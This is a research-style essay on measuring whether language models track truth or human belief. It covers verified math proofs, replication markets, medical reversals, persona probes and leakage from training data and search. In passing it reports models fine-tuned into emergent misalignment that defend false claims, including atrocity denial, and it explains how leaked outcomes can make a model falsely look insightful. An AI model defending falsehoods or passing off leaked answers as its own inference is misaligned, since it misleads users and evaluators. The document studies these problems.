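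Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, makes this possible. For FrontierMath Erdős, a model has to submit a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. A separate program called Comparator then checks that the submission proves exactly the required statement, doesn't change any definitions the statement uses, and assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also replays the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the part of the software that verifies each step. The model works in a different container, so it can't affect these checks by altering its own copy of the software.

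Comparator cannot check whether the Lean statement means the same thing as the original problem. The second DeepMind team's agent worked on Problem 741, which concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. Mathematicians define density in several ways. For part of the problem, the agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and the claim is still open under a third. The answer could therefore be "no", "yes" or unknown, depending on which definition the labelers had in mind. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four problems among the nine settled statements as unambiguously resolved.

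It matters less who writes the Lean proof, because the kernel would reject a false step from any author. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Willison (2026) reports that Astra, the company's own model, turned the argument into Lean in 17 hours. The kernel's check does not rely on trusting Astra or OpenAI, but people still have to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

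Many, but not all, of the October manuscripts have Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company soon withdrew three of these. A tester should leave out results without Lean proofs until mathematicians have refereed them. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating claims that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt as unverified until others can replicate them. His doubt is about how OpenAI got the proofs, and a correct proof settles the question regardless of how it was found.

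A proof is also weak evidence of whether a model tracks the truth or people's beliefs. Astra disproved the coloring conjecture in all six of its attempts, although the three people who posed it suspected it was true. But a false conjecture has no valid proof, so a model that shared their suspicion could only have failed or changed its mind. The tester should ask the model how likely the conjecture is to be true before the model starts looking for a proof. Models that can't solve a problem can still give a probability, including the four that settled no problems in FrontierMath Erdős.

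People's opinions may also influence the search. The hobbyists who worked on Problem 333 noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems sound easier. OpenAI's prompt for the October problems also told the model that it was meant to solve them even if they were "open". If the hobbyists were right, the model was responding to a problem's reputation, though that reputation is a belief about difficulty, not about which answer is correct.

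### Which problems get solved

A mathematical problem gets an answer only if someone can solve it, so the settled problems are the tractable ones, whereas an election produces a result even if it was hard to predict. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. People are also least likely to have recorded a belief about obscure problems. Experts have opinions about famous problems, but few famous problems get settled.

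How hard a problem is to solve can also depend on its answer. A single example can disprove a general claim, while a proof has to cover every case. Timothy Gowers, quoted in Tsai's *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (2026), observes that the most notable results from language models have tended to be examples or counterexamples. Suppose perfectly calibrated experts give each of 100 conjectures a probability of 0.8, and 80 are true and 20 are false. If AI systems settle 10% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones, the tester will see 8 proofs and 10 disproofs. Only 44% of the settled conjectures are true, so the experts look badly overconfident.

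In general, if s₁ is the chance that a true conjecture gets settled and s₀ the chance that a false one does, the share of true conjectures among those settled is

bs₁ / (bs₁ + (1 − b)s₀),

where b is the experts' calibrated belief. This equals b only if s₁ = s₀.

Some collections of open problems allow only one answer because they ask for an object that a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties. A model can show that the object exists by producing it, but if it doesn't exist, the problem stays open forever. FrontierMath Erdős avoids this by accepting a proof of either answer, although one may still be much easier to prove.

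Gasarch's third poll contains a clever measure of this effect. He asked people who believed that P and NP differ to imagine three respected experts knocking on their door at 3 a.m. The experts announce that someone has settled the question, then run off without saying which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 17 now thought that P equals NP. A fast algorithm might turn up at any time, but a proof that none exists seemed to be a long way off. (Some people also took a hint from the experts' specialties.)

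A tester could use the same idea by asking labelers, "If someone settles this by 2030, which answer do you expect?" Their answers would then apply to the problems the tester will be able to score.

The coefficient c is less vulnerable than the average surprise, because it compares problems on which people held the same belief. That comparison is still fair if true and false conjectures only differ in how often they get settled. But a problem with a short solution that everyone overlooked is easier to settle, and a model is also more likely to lean toward the correct answer. So c measured on settled problems will probably be too high for open ones.

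### Results that only a few people know

Answers that someone has found but not yet published avoid some of these difficulties. In mathematics, the First Proof project collects problems that arose in its contributors' own research, which they had solved but never posted online, so no AI system had to supply the answers. In the second round, four AI systems tried ten problems and 30 experts refereed the proofs. Seven problems received at least one passing grade. If the organizers also asked other mathematicians to predict whether each claim was true before releasing the solutions, the problems would serve as later-resolved questions.

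BrainBench, a test introduced in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), comes closer to this for experiments. Each item has two versions of an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, with the same background and methods, but one has the real finding and the other an altered one. People choose the version they think is real. A language model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. In one example, the original has a perplexity of 1.459 and the altered version 2.173, so the model gets it right.

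Guessing would be right half the time. The experts were right on about 63% of items and the models on about 81%. The models were also right more often when they were more confident, as measured by the difference between the two perplexities.

That is a big advantage over individual experts, but the fair comparison is again with their combined judgment. If nine experts are each right 63% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 79% of the time. Real experts share some errors, so their majority would be right less often. The researchers recorded each person's choices, confidence and expertise, so the share of experts who chose each version could serve as B.

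BrainBench isn't quite a set of later-resolved questions, because the journal had published the findings before people made their choices. The participants could have read them, and the models could have been trained on them. Someone also had to write the altered findings, which raises the same problem as staged evidence. A model may detect that a sentence fits its abstract badly without using any knowledge of the brain.

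*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text in reverse order also did well on BrainBench, so they evidently don't need to read as people do. But the reversed text still contains the expectations of the scientists who wrote it, so the result doesn't show that the models' choices are independent of scientists' beliefs.

A cleaner version would use experiments that are finished but unpublished. Before the paper came out, experts and a model would each read the methods and give a probability for each possible finding. Both would be predicting the real result, so no one would need to invent a false one.

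## What do overturned findings add?

Overturned findings add questions that experts thought they could already answer, whereas almost nobody knows an unpublished result. For example, doctors believed a treatment worked and used it, or psychologists believed an effect was real and cited it, and later research found otherwise. Because the experts were often confident, the later results can be very surprising.

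### Medical practices that failed a trial

A medical reversal occurs when a randomized trial finds that a practice already in use is no better than an older or less intensive one. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, searched for reversals in *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. From 3,017 articles reporting randomized trials of medical practices, they set aside 1,373 that tested new practices and 1,229 that found positive or inconclusive results for established practices. That left 415 possible reversals. They dropped 19 that systematic reviews (studies that pool the evidence on a question) had refuted, leaving 396.

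One of these is about compression stockings. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore thigh-length stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5% of those who didn't, and the stockings caused more adverse events (5% against 1%).

Other outcomes on the list are less certain. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. The list includes annual mammograms for women in their forties, based on a trial in which deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower among the women offered screening. The margin of error ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the trial couldn't show whether screening works. A truth-tracking model that gave screening a good chance of saving some lives would still be marked wrong.

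It's also uncertain what doctors believed, because nobody recorded it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could document its use outside trials. But following a guideline, like voting in Gasarch's polls, doesn't show how confident a doctor is in the answer. For vitamin A supplements in newborns, another item on the list, one expert group recommended a dose while the World Health Organization considered the evidence insufficient, so it would be wrong to record the belief as a confident "yes".

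*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, which covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices. Systematic reviews had confirmed only 20 of the reversals, and 41 had no pooled analysis. A tester who wants reliable outcomes would have to discard most of the 64.

### Contradicting every consensus

A model can get a perfect score on a list of reversals, or on any set made up only of surprising items, by contradicting the experts. Here it doesn't need to know what they believed, because the accepted answer was "yes" all 396 times and it can always answer "no".

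The remedy is to include practices that trials upheld. An earlier review, *A decade of reversal* (2013), makes this easier because it counted them separately. It covered ten years of articles in one leading journal, and classified an existing practice as reaffirmed if it did better than a lesser standard of care. Of 363 articles that tested an existing practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and the rest were inconclusive. Combining the reversals with the reaffirmations removes the advantage of a fixed answer:

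| Model | Right on 146 reversals | Right on 138 reaffirmations | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "it works" | 0 | 138 | 49% |
| Always answers "it doesn't work" | 146 | 0 | 51% |
| Knows every answer | 146 | 138 | 100% |

The longer list from 2019 would need more work before a tester could use it this way, because the 1,229 trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues set aside include both the practices that held up and inconclusive ones.

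### Researchers who bet on replications

To replicate a finding, researchers repeat the original study with new participants and see whether they get the same result. Several large projects have done this for dozens of findings at a time, and in four of them other researchers bet on the results beforehand. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pools the data from those four projects, which cover 103 findings.

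Participants first estimated in a survey how likely each finding was to replicate. They then traded on the same findings in prediction markets, using tokens that the organizers exchanged for money at the end. Traders could read the original paper and the plan for the replication, but nobody outside the project knew the result. In most of the projects, a finding counted as replicated if the new study showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

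| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average final price | Market favored the right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (three journals, 2008) | 40 | 15 | 0.56 | 28 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 0.75 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 0.64 | 18 |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 13 | 0.63 | 18 |
| Total | 103 | 50 | 0.63 | 75 |

(The totals are sums of the rows. Gordon and colleagues give some of them as one higher.)

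These markets are the best collection of overturned findings for this test. They recorded beliefs as probabilities before the outcomes were known, so a tester can calculate how surprising each outcome was. They also include the findings that held up. The markets favored replication for 72 findings, of which 47 replicated and 25 didn't. They favored failure for the other 31, of which 28 failed and three replicated. A model that always contradicted the market would be right only on the 25 and the three, or 28 of the 103.

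The correlation between price and outcome was 0.58, well below the 0.94 in the earlier example of ordinary labels. Belief and truth therefore differ much more often here.

The market prices need adjusting before anyone uses them as beliefs. They averaged 0.63, but only 49% of the findings replicated. A model could subtract 14 points from every price and improve on the market's Brier score by about 0.02 without any information about which findings were sound. Anyone who had read that many psychology findings fail to replicate could make a similar correction. The prices were also too close together. The spread and correlation that Gordon and colleagues report imply that a finding priced ten points higher was about 14 points more likely to replicate. For a finding rated ten points higher in the survey averages, the difference was about 20 points. As with the underconfident labelers earlier,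 the tester should replace each belief with the observed replication rate at that level of belief.

A model could also earn a high c from a simple rule about p-values, without understanding the research. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. About 74% of the findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Those rates imply that someone who predicted replication only for the first group would have been right on about 75 of the 103 findings, the same number as the market. Traders could see the p-values, but Gordon and colleagues don't report whether p-values still help predict outcomes once the market price is known, so a tester should check this.

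The traders were mostly academics, who may judge research differently from the people who label data for AI companies. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a doctorate in psychology judged 27 findings, and their predictions were 59% accurate. Accuracy rose to 67% when participants were told how strong the original evidence was. The findings were the same in both cases, so this is a small example of changing people's beliefs without changing the facts.

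### The results of SCORE

The largest project of this kind is SCORE, funded by the US defense research agency DARPA. It published its main results in April 2026. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, covering fields such as economics, education and psychology. Most of the replications were large enough to almost always detect an effect of the original size.

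The replications found a significant effect in the same direction as the original, the usual criterion for success, for 49% of the papers. They found a significant effect in the opposite direction for another 10%, and no significant effect for the remaining 40% or so. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%. The strictest required the original effect to fall within the new study's margin of error. The most lenient combined the old and new data, so the original data helped determine whether the paper replicated. So for many papers the outcome, Y, depends on the criterion the tester chooses. The tester should choose it before seeing the model's answers, and should ask the model and the labelers the same question.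 "Will a new study find a significant effect in the same direction?" has a clearer answer than "Is this finding true?" Tyner and colleagues point out that a sound finding can fail to replicate, for example because the new study was badly designed or differed in an important way.

Two teams collected human forecasts for SCORE. Replication Markets used surveys and betting, and repliCATS used structured group discussions. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, report that the teams made forecasts for 3,000 papers. When checked against 37 high-powered replications, Replication Markets was right 73% of the time and repliCATS 68%. With only 37 replications, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Most of the forecasts have no outcome to compare with.

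The data from the discussion groups are more detailed than a market price. *repliCATS-SCORE* contains each participant's judgments and written reasons from two rounds. A tester could use the judgments to train copies of a model on different people's beliefs. The reasons would help show what evidence the labelers had considered.

SCORE also tried to predict replication automatically. Three teams built systems, including one in which software bots traded in a simulated market, but none was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). These were specialized systems from a program that began in 2019, so their results are weak evidence about what a current language model could do.

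### Matching overturned findings with upheld ones

Even when the test includes upheld findings, the overturned ones may differ in ways that make it too easy. They may come from a less reliable field, or people may have doubted them from the start. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing findings in pairs.

1. Take a finding that people favored but that failed to replicate.
2. Find one that did replicate and had nearly the same market price.
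3. Where possible, choose one from the same field and with similarly strong original evidence.
4. Ask the model for the probability that each finding replicates, and check which gets the higher number.

The 103 findings could provide up to 25 such pairs, one for each failure among the 72 that the markets favored. A model that always outputs "no", repeats the market's price, or reverses it gives both findings in a pair the same probability, so it scores 50% if a tie counts as half a point. Because belief is the same within each pair, the average difference between the model's two probabilities also estimates c, the coefficient on the outcome in the earlier regression.

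The Brier score would be misleading here, because the tester has chosen the findings by their outcomes. Of the 72 favored findings, 47 replicated, or 65%. An honest model with only this information would give each finding a probability of 0.65. Exactly half of the matched set replicated, so this model would score 0.27, worse than the 0.25 for answering 0.5 to everything. To correct for this, the tester can multiply the model's odds by the share of upheld findings kept, 25/47, divided by the share of overturned findings kept, which is 1. This changes the odds from 47 to 25 to even, so 0.65 becomes 0.5.

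How closely to match depends on what the tester wants to learn. If the two findings in each pair have similar p-values, a model can't succeed just by applying the rule of thumb about p-values. But if the tester matches on every sign of weak research, even an honest and well-informed model will have little evidence for telling them apart. In medicine, a tester could pair a reversed practice with a reaffirmed one from the same specialty, but could match beliefs about the practices only roughly, for example by how strongly guidelines recommended each one.

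### What a model represents when it plays Darwin

Some overturned beliefs are much older. Physicists in Charles Darwin's time thought that light traveled through a substance called the luminiferous aether, which doesn't exist. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used beliefs like this to study what happens inside a language model when it plays a historical character.

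They chose 15 personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were generic figures such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona they had 120 statements in each of several categories, four of which cover every combination of past belief and present truth:

| | The persona would have accepted it | The persona would have rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| True today | Era-true | Era-disbelieved |
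| False today | Era-believed | Era-false |

With equal numbers of statements in the four categories, past belief and truth are uncorrelated. The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false and cover similar topics, so only the persona's attitude should differ.

Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, using 800 true and 800 false statements of ordinary fact. The probe gave era-true statements an average score of 0.41, era-believed ones −1.10 and era-false ones −0.97. Falsehoods that people once believed scored no higher than those they had always rejected.

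A second probe, trained to tell era-believed statements from era-false ones, was right 95.2% of the time. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.003, no further from zero than expected for two random directions. The model therefore appears to represent what an era accepted and what is true as separate properties.

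The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than the truth probe's scores. The second probe learned only from false statements, so truth couldn't have helped it tell them apart, and most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway. If the truth probe had been picking up whatever people of the time believed, it would have given higher scores to the statements they believed.

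The researchers then made the model adopt the personas in four ways:

- A prompt described the character and told the model to play the part.
- The model read up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which didn't give a name.
- Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training started from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character answers, then trained it further on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

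Prompting made the model identify as the character every time, and fine-tuning did so 98% of the time. Neither changed the truth scores much. Prompting lowered the scores of all kinds of statement, but lowered them about half as much for era-believed statements as for era-false ones. The biographical questions had a similar selective effect. The shift was too small to move the era's false beliefs into the range of true statements.

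To test how committed the models were to a false claim, Sturgeon and colleagues presented the claim as something the model had said, then objected that many experts disagree. They also asked follow-up questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they trained models on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The table gives the shift on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

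| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because its shift was measured on different falsehoods, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. These models also defended false claims about neutral subjects, so part of their commitment was a general tendency to defend claims regardless of subject.

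The deeper character training changed more than how the model spoke. The model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before, and a probe retrained on its activations scored those truths lower. But the training also rotated the truth direction, so the measured size of the change depends on the probe. At the layer where the effect was clearest, era-believed statements rose by 0.20 relative to era-false ones on the retrained probe, but by only 0.04 on the original. To check whether the retrained probe was just detecting the era's beliefs, the researchers removed the second probe's direction from the activations, and about 61% of the rise remained.

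Training on human labels could change only what a model says, as ordinary fine-tuning mostly did here. A tester may then still be able to find a representation of the truth that the answers leave out. Or it could work more like the deeper training, in which case the representation may also shift toward the labelers' beliefs. The study doesn't show which is more likely, because no one trained these models on a labeler's judgments.

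No one recorded what the personas believed, either. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the statements, and a later version checked them. The instructions for writing them may also have made the two kinds of falsehood easy to tell apart. Opus 4.6 had to use superseded theories and genuine misconceptions for era-believed statements, but it could invent historical events for era-false ones. The second probe's 95.2% accuracy might partly reflect the difference between an old theory and an invented event. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the truth probe may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is.

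The most important limit is that today's labelers don't believe in the aether either, so a model that represented only what educated people now believe would give era-believed and era-false statements the same low scores. The study can therefore distinguish truth from past belief but not from present belief. Scores from a model trained only on text from Darwin's lifetime would be more informative, because that model would have no modern consensus to draw on.

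The replication markets could also help close this gap, provided the results weren't in the model's training data. A tester could train the truth probe on undisputed facts, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, then apply it to the matched pairs. If the probe tracks current belief, the two findings in a pair should score about the same, since researchers found them equally credible. If it tracks truth, and the model encodes information the traders missed, the finding that replicated should tend to score higher.

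## What if the model has already read the answer?

The results of the 103 replications that researchers bet on have been public since at least 2021, so a recent model has probably been trained on many of them. Leakage occurs when a model is exposed to an outcome that was meant to be hidden from it, or to text written after that outcome. The model can then give the true answer without tracking the truth.

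### Why current opinion looks like truth

Once an outcome, Y, is public, people change their beliefs to nearly match it. Suppose psychologists gave a finding an 80% chance of replicating, and it failed to replicate. Their recorded belief, B, is still 0.8, but anyone who has read about the failure will now doubt the finding.

A model trained on later text can imitate what people believe today instead of what the original judges believed. Its answers will then match the outcomes, and the regression M = a + bB + cY will give b = 0 and c = 1, just as it would for an honest model that knows every answer. The test can still distinguish a model that tracks the truth from one that imitates past beliefs, but not from one that imitates current beliefs. The probes on falsehoods from Darwin's time had the same limit.

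Training two copies on different labelers doesn't solve this problem. If both copies have read the outcomes and repeat current opinion, they will agree with each other (d near zero) and predict the outcomes well (a high c). That result would otherwise be the strongest evidence that they track the truth.

Partial leakage is harder to notice. Suppose a belief-tracking model has read the outcomes of a random 32% of the thousand questions in the earlier example. It repeats current opinion on those and the labelers' original belief on the rest. Its average answer is 0.68B + 0.32Y, so b = 0.68 and c = 0.32. Its Brier score is 0.68 × 0.21, or about 0.14. The honest model with a signal that is right 80% of the time had the same coefficients and score.

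The one remaining difference is that the leaky model gives probabilities of 0 or 1 on the questions it has read about. Spiro used a similar sign when he set aside the questions that all three models got right with extreme confidence. But a model that hedges, or has only partly memorized an outcome, won't show such a clear sign.

### How the answer gets in

The most obvious place for a model to have read the answer is its training text. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, and the training text is supposed to contain nothing written after that date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn testers not to rely on it. Developers publish the date to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and it may apply only to the first stage of training. The human preferences they collect after that stage can carry some information about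 events after the cutoff.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023, and the model answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November. The researchers can't be sure that this was leakage, because in October the press had already discussed a possible visit, and the model could have guessed the date.

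A model can also find the answer through search. Forecasting systems often look up news, so a tester who asks about past events has to restrict the search to pages from before the labeling time. Search engines offer date filters, but websites update old pages without changing the date, and add sidebars and comments that mention recent events. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, among pages from January to September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October.

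*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measured how often this happens, using nearly 400 resolved forecasting questions on each of two search engines:

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where at least one page contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Questions where a page directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

A forecasting model using Google's results had a Brier score of 0.24 when the pages contained no leaks and 0.10 when they contained strong leaks. That improvement is twice as large as the honest model's gain from its extra signal. Leakage was worst for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, probably because older pages have had more time to change. Alur and colleagues' system also searched the news, so the positive weight on it is only as reliable as the date limits on its search.

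A program can discard articles that obviously contain later information, but it will miss some. It may also remove articles that were misleading before someone updated them, making forecasting look easier than it was. *Temporal Leakage* recommends searching saved copies of the web from the right date instead. Even then, a modern search engine may rank old pages using information about what has happened since. Paleka and colleagues found that a search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. An older or simpler ranking method would avoid this, though it might find fewer useful pages.

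The wording of a question can also give away the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knew it was being tested in 2025 on questions with known answers could deduce that the answer was "no". Forecasters in 2021 couldn't have used this clue, so it would raise c even if the model knew nothing about the queen's health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed such deductions. A tester can avoid the problem by using a question only if every possible answer could have become known by the time of the test.

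Questions that a program writes from news reports have a related fault, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly "yes". Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on the text of such questions, without access to news. It correctly answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions from one news-based dataset, where guessing would get half right, but only 55% of the questions from Metaculus. Turtel and colleagues reduced this risk by writing their questions only from articles published before each cutoff date.

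Finally, a model may have read other people's forecasts. On the prediction site Manifold, people had been betting since May 2023 on whether an AI system would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. If the tester uses the bettors' probability as B, a model that copies it will have a higher b.

Copying a later forecast is worse, because it can raise c. Suppose a tester takes B from the Grok 4 market in the week before Elon Musk's announcement, but the model has read the much higher price from the day after. The model will seem to have found something the traders missed, although it is only repeating what traders believed a few days later. The tester should therefore take B from the latest forecast the model could have read. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model improves on it,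 which is close to what the weight w measures.

They also acknowledge they haven't proved that any of these faults inflated the published results, but they argue that such results are hard to trust when models could have exploited the faults.

### Questions that resolve after the cutoff

The cleanest remedy is to ask the model about events that haven't happened yet, record its answers and wait. This can take months or years, so testers often use questions that resolved between the model's training cutoff and the test. Because the cutoff date is unreliable, Paleka and colleagues suggest skipping the first few months after it. It is safer to use only questions that resolved after the model's release, since most developers don't change a model's weights after that, though they may add recent facts to its standing instructions.

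This leaves only a short period to draw questions from. Paleka and colleagues show that cutoffs have moved closer to release dates and that developers release new models more often. Suppose a model's training text ends in January, and in October its developer replaces it with a model whose text runs to August. The tester has at most nine months of outcomes for the first model, and has to discard most of those questions and write new ones to test the second, so the two models can't be compared on the full set. If developers start updating their models continuously, the period could disappear.

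A short period also favors questions that resolve quickly. Elections and product launches fit into nine months, but finding out whether a scientific result holds up usually takes much longer. The SCORE project published its main results in April 2026, so its replications can cleanly test only models trained on text from before then. Older collections, such as the medical reversals, are already unsuitable for any model trained on modern text.

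### Telling a model to forget

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much easier. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 Metaculus questions, and concluded that it doesn't work. The prompt told each model to use only what people knew before a date that preceded all the outcomes. If the instruction worked, a model would do no better on questions that resolved before its real cutoff than on those that resolved after it.

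Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction. One version has the model first state its cutoff in a short sentence. Another has it first recall a relevant fact from before the cutoff, with its date. The combined prompt has the model do both, in that order.

Their hardest questions concern plans that later events upset. For example, Morocco was due to host the 2015 Africa Cup of Nations, but Equatorial Guinea hosted it instead. A model told to use only knowledge from before 2010 should answer "Morocco". The researchers kept only questions that all the models could answer correctly without a cutoff, so they knew that the models had the later information. The table gives the share of 689 such questions on which each model still gave the later answer:

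| Model | Basic instruction | Basic instruction, with step-by-step reasoning | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49% | 58% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | 26% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 33% | 18% |

The combined prompt helped all three models, but even the best result is poor for this purpose. If a belief-tracking model revealed the outcome on 18% of all questions, it would have c = 0.18 without inferring anything. Step-by-step reasoning made all three models worse, though gpt-oss-120b only slightly. Asai and colleagues suspect that the reasoning led the models to recall events from after the cutoff.

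The prompts did better on a simpler task. The researchers asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The model correctly said "no" 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 90% with the combined prompt. But "no" was always the right answer, so a prompt that only made the model say "no" more often would also have raised the score.

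Asai and colleagues say that their method "cannot guarantee true forgetting". Even if a prompt worked perfectly, a model could read an instruction to answer as if it were 2010 as a request to say what people believed in 2010. It may then report B because the tester asked for it, which would reveal little about whose beliefs it reports when the prompt gives no date.

### Models that have read only old text

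A model can't repeat an answer that nobody had written down when its training text ended. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, released in April 2026. It was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. The researchers chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works from that year had expired.

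A program removed documents containing phrases that were too modern, but some later material got through. An earlier version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in if a library recorded the wrong date for a document or an old book has a modern introduction. The newest software for transcribing scanned pages makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

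Modern knowledge can also enter such a model when it is trained into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, to judge talkie's answers during training, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behavior. In this test, some of the beliefs talkie expresses could therefore come from the judge rather than from 1930.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were stricter. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English text published between 1700 and 1913. To train it to follow instructions, they used answers built from passages in the old sources, with almost every word taken from the passage.

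They checked the cutoff with 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025. As expected, descriptions of events after 1913 were generally less predictable to TypewriterLM than descriptions of earlier ones. They also asked the model to explain 1,744 of the events and give their dates. The strict criterion required the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question. The lenient criterion didn't require the year.

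| Model | Before the cutoff: strict | Before the cutoff: lenient | After the cutoff: strict | After the cutoff: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie (chat version) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (better chat version) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The low rates in the right-hand columns suggest that very little leaked, but they are low partly because the models are weak. A model that can correctly date and explain only 6% of the events it was supposed to learn about would also fail to recall most of what leaked. A stronger model could recall more from the same amount of later text, which would make the test less reliable.

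TypewriterLM had also learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalog gave that date to every volume, including those printed after 1913.

Classical Chinese texts are even harder to date, because many digital collections don't record when a book was written. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first assigned each book to whichever dynasty its opening lines mentioned first, intending to exclude text written after 1840. But when the resulting model was given a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one current in 1840, it correctly predicted the next, which began in 1851. Liu then dated the books again and removed passages written after the cutoff, but a further search still found 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924 in one medical text. None of the tests on the new model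 would have detected such remnants, so a model can pass tests of its cutoff and still have read the answer to a particular question.

A modern model can also be good at imitating the writing of an earlier period. The benchmark *Chronologic*, by Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), has 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, with answers taken mostly from texts of the time. For example, a model might have to write what an Indian historian would have said in 1922 about the origins of Western education in India. Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to authentic answers and to false or anachronistic ones. On this measure, talkie did best of seven open models, though by a small margin. When models wrote their own answers, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 out of 100 on knowledge and inference, and talkie's chat version scored 23.

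Astra's score shows that it can describe what people of the period knew and thought, which is the skill a human simulator needs, but not that it can set aside what happened later. The benchmark also doesn't test whether talkie can foresee anything, since a good answer is one that fits the period.

### What an old model would have to infer

The most capable models were trained on text that reveals the outcomes, and the models that weren't are much weaker. A model trained only on old text learns the era's beliefs without the later answers, but if it infers no more than people did at the time, its answers will match theirs whether it tracks the truth or their beliefs.

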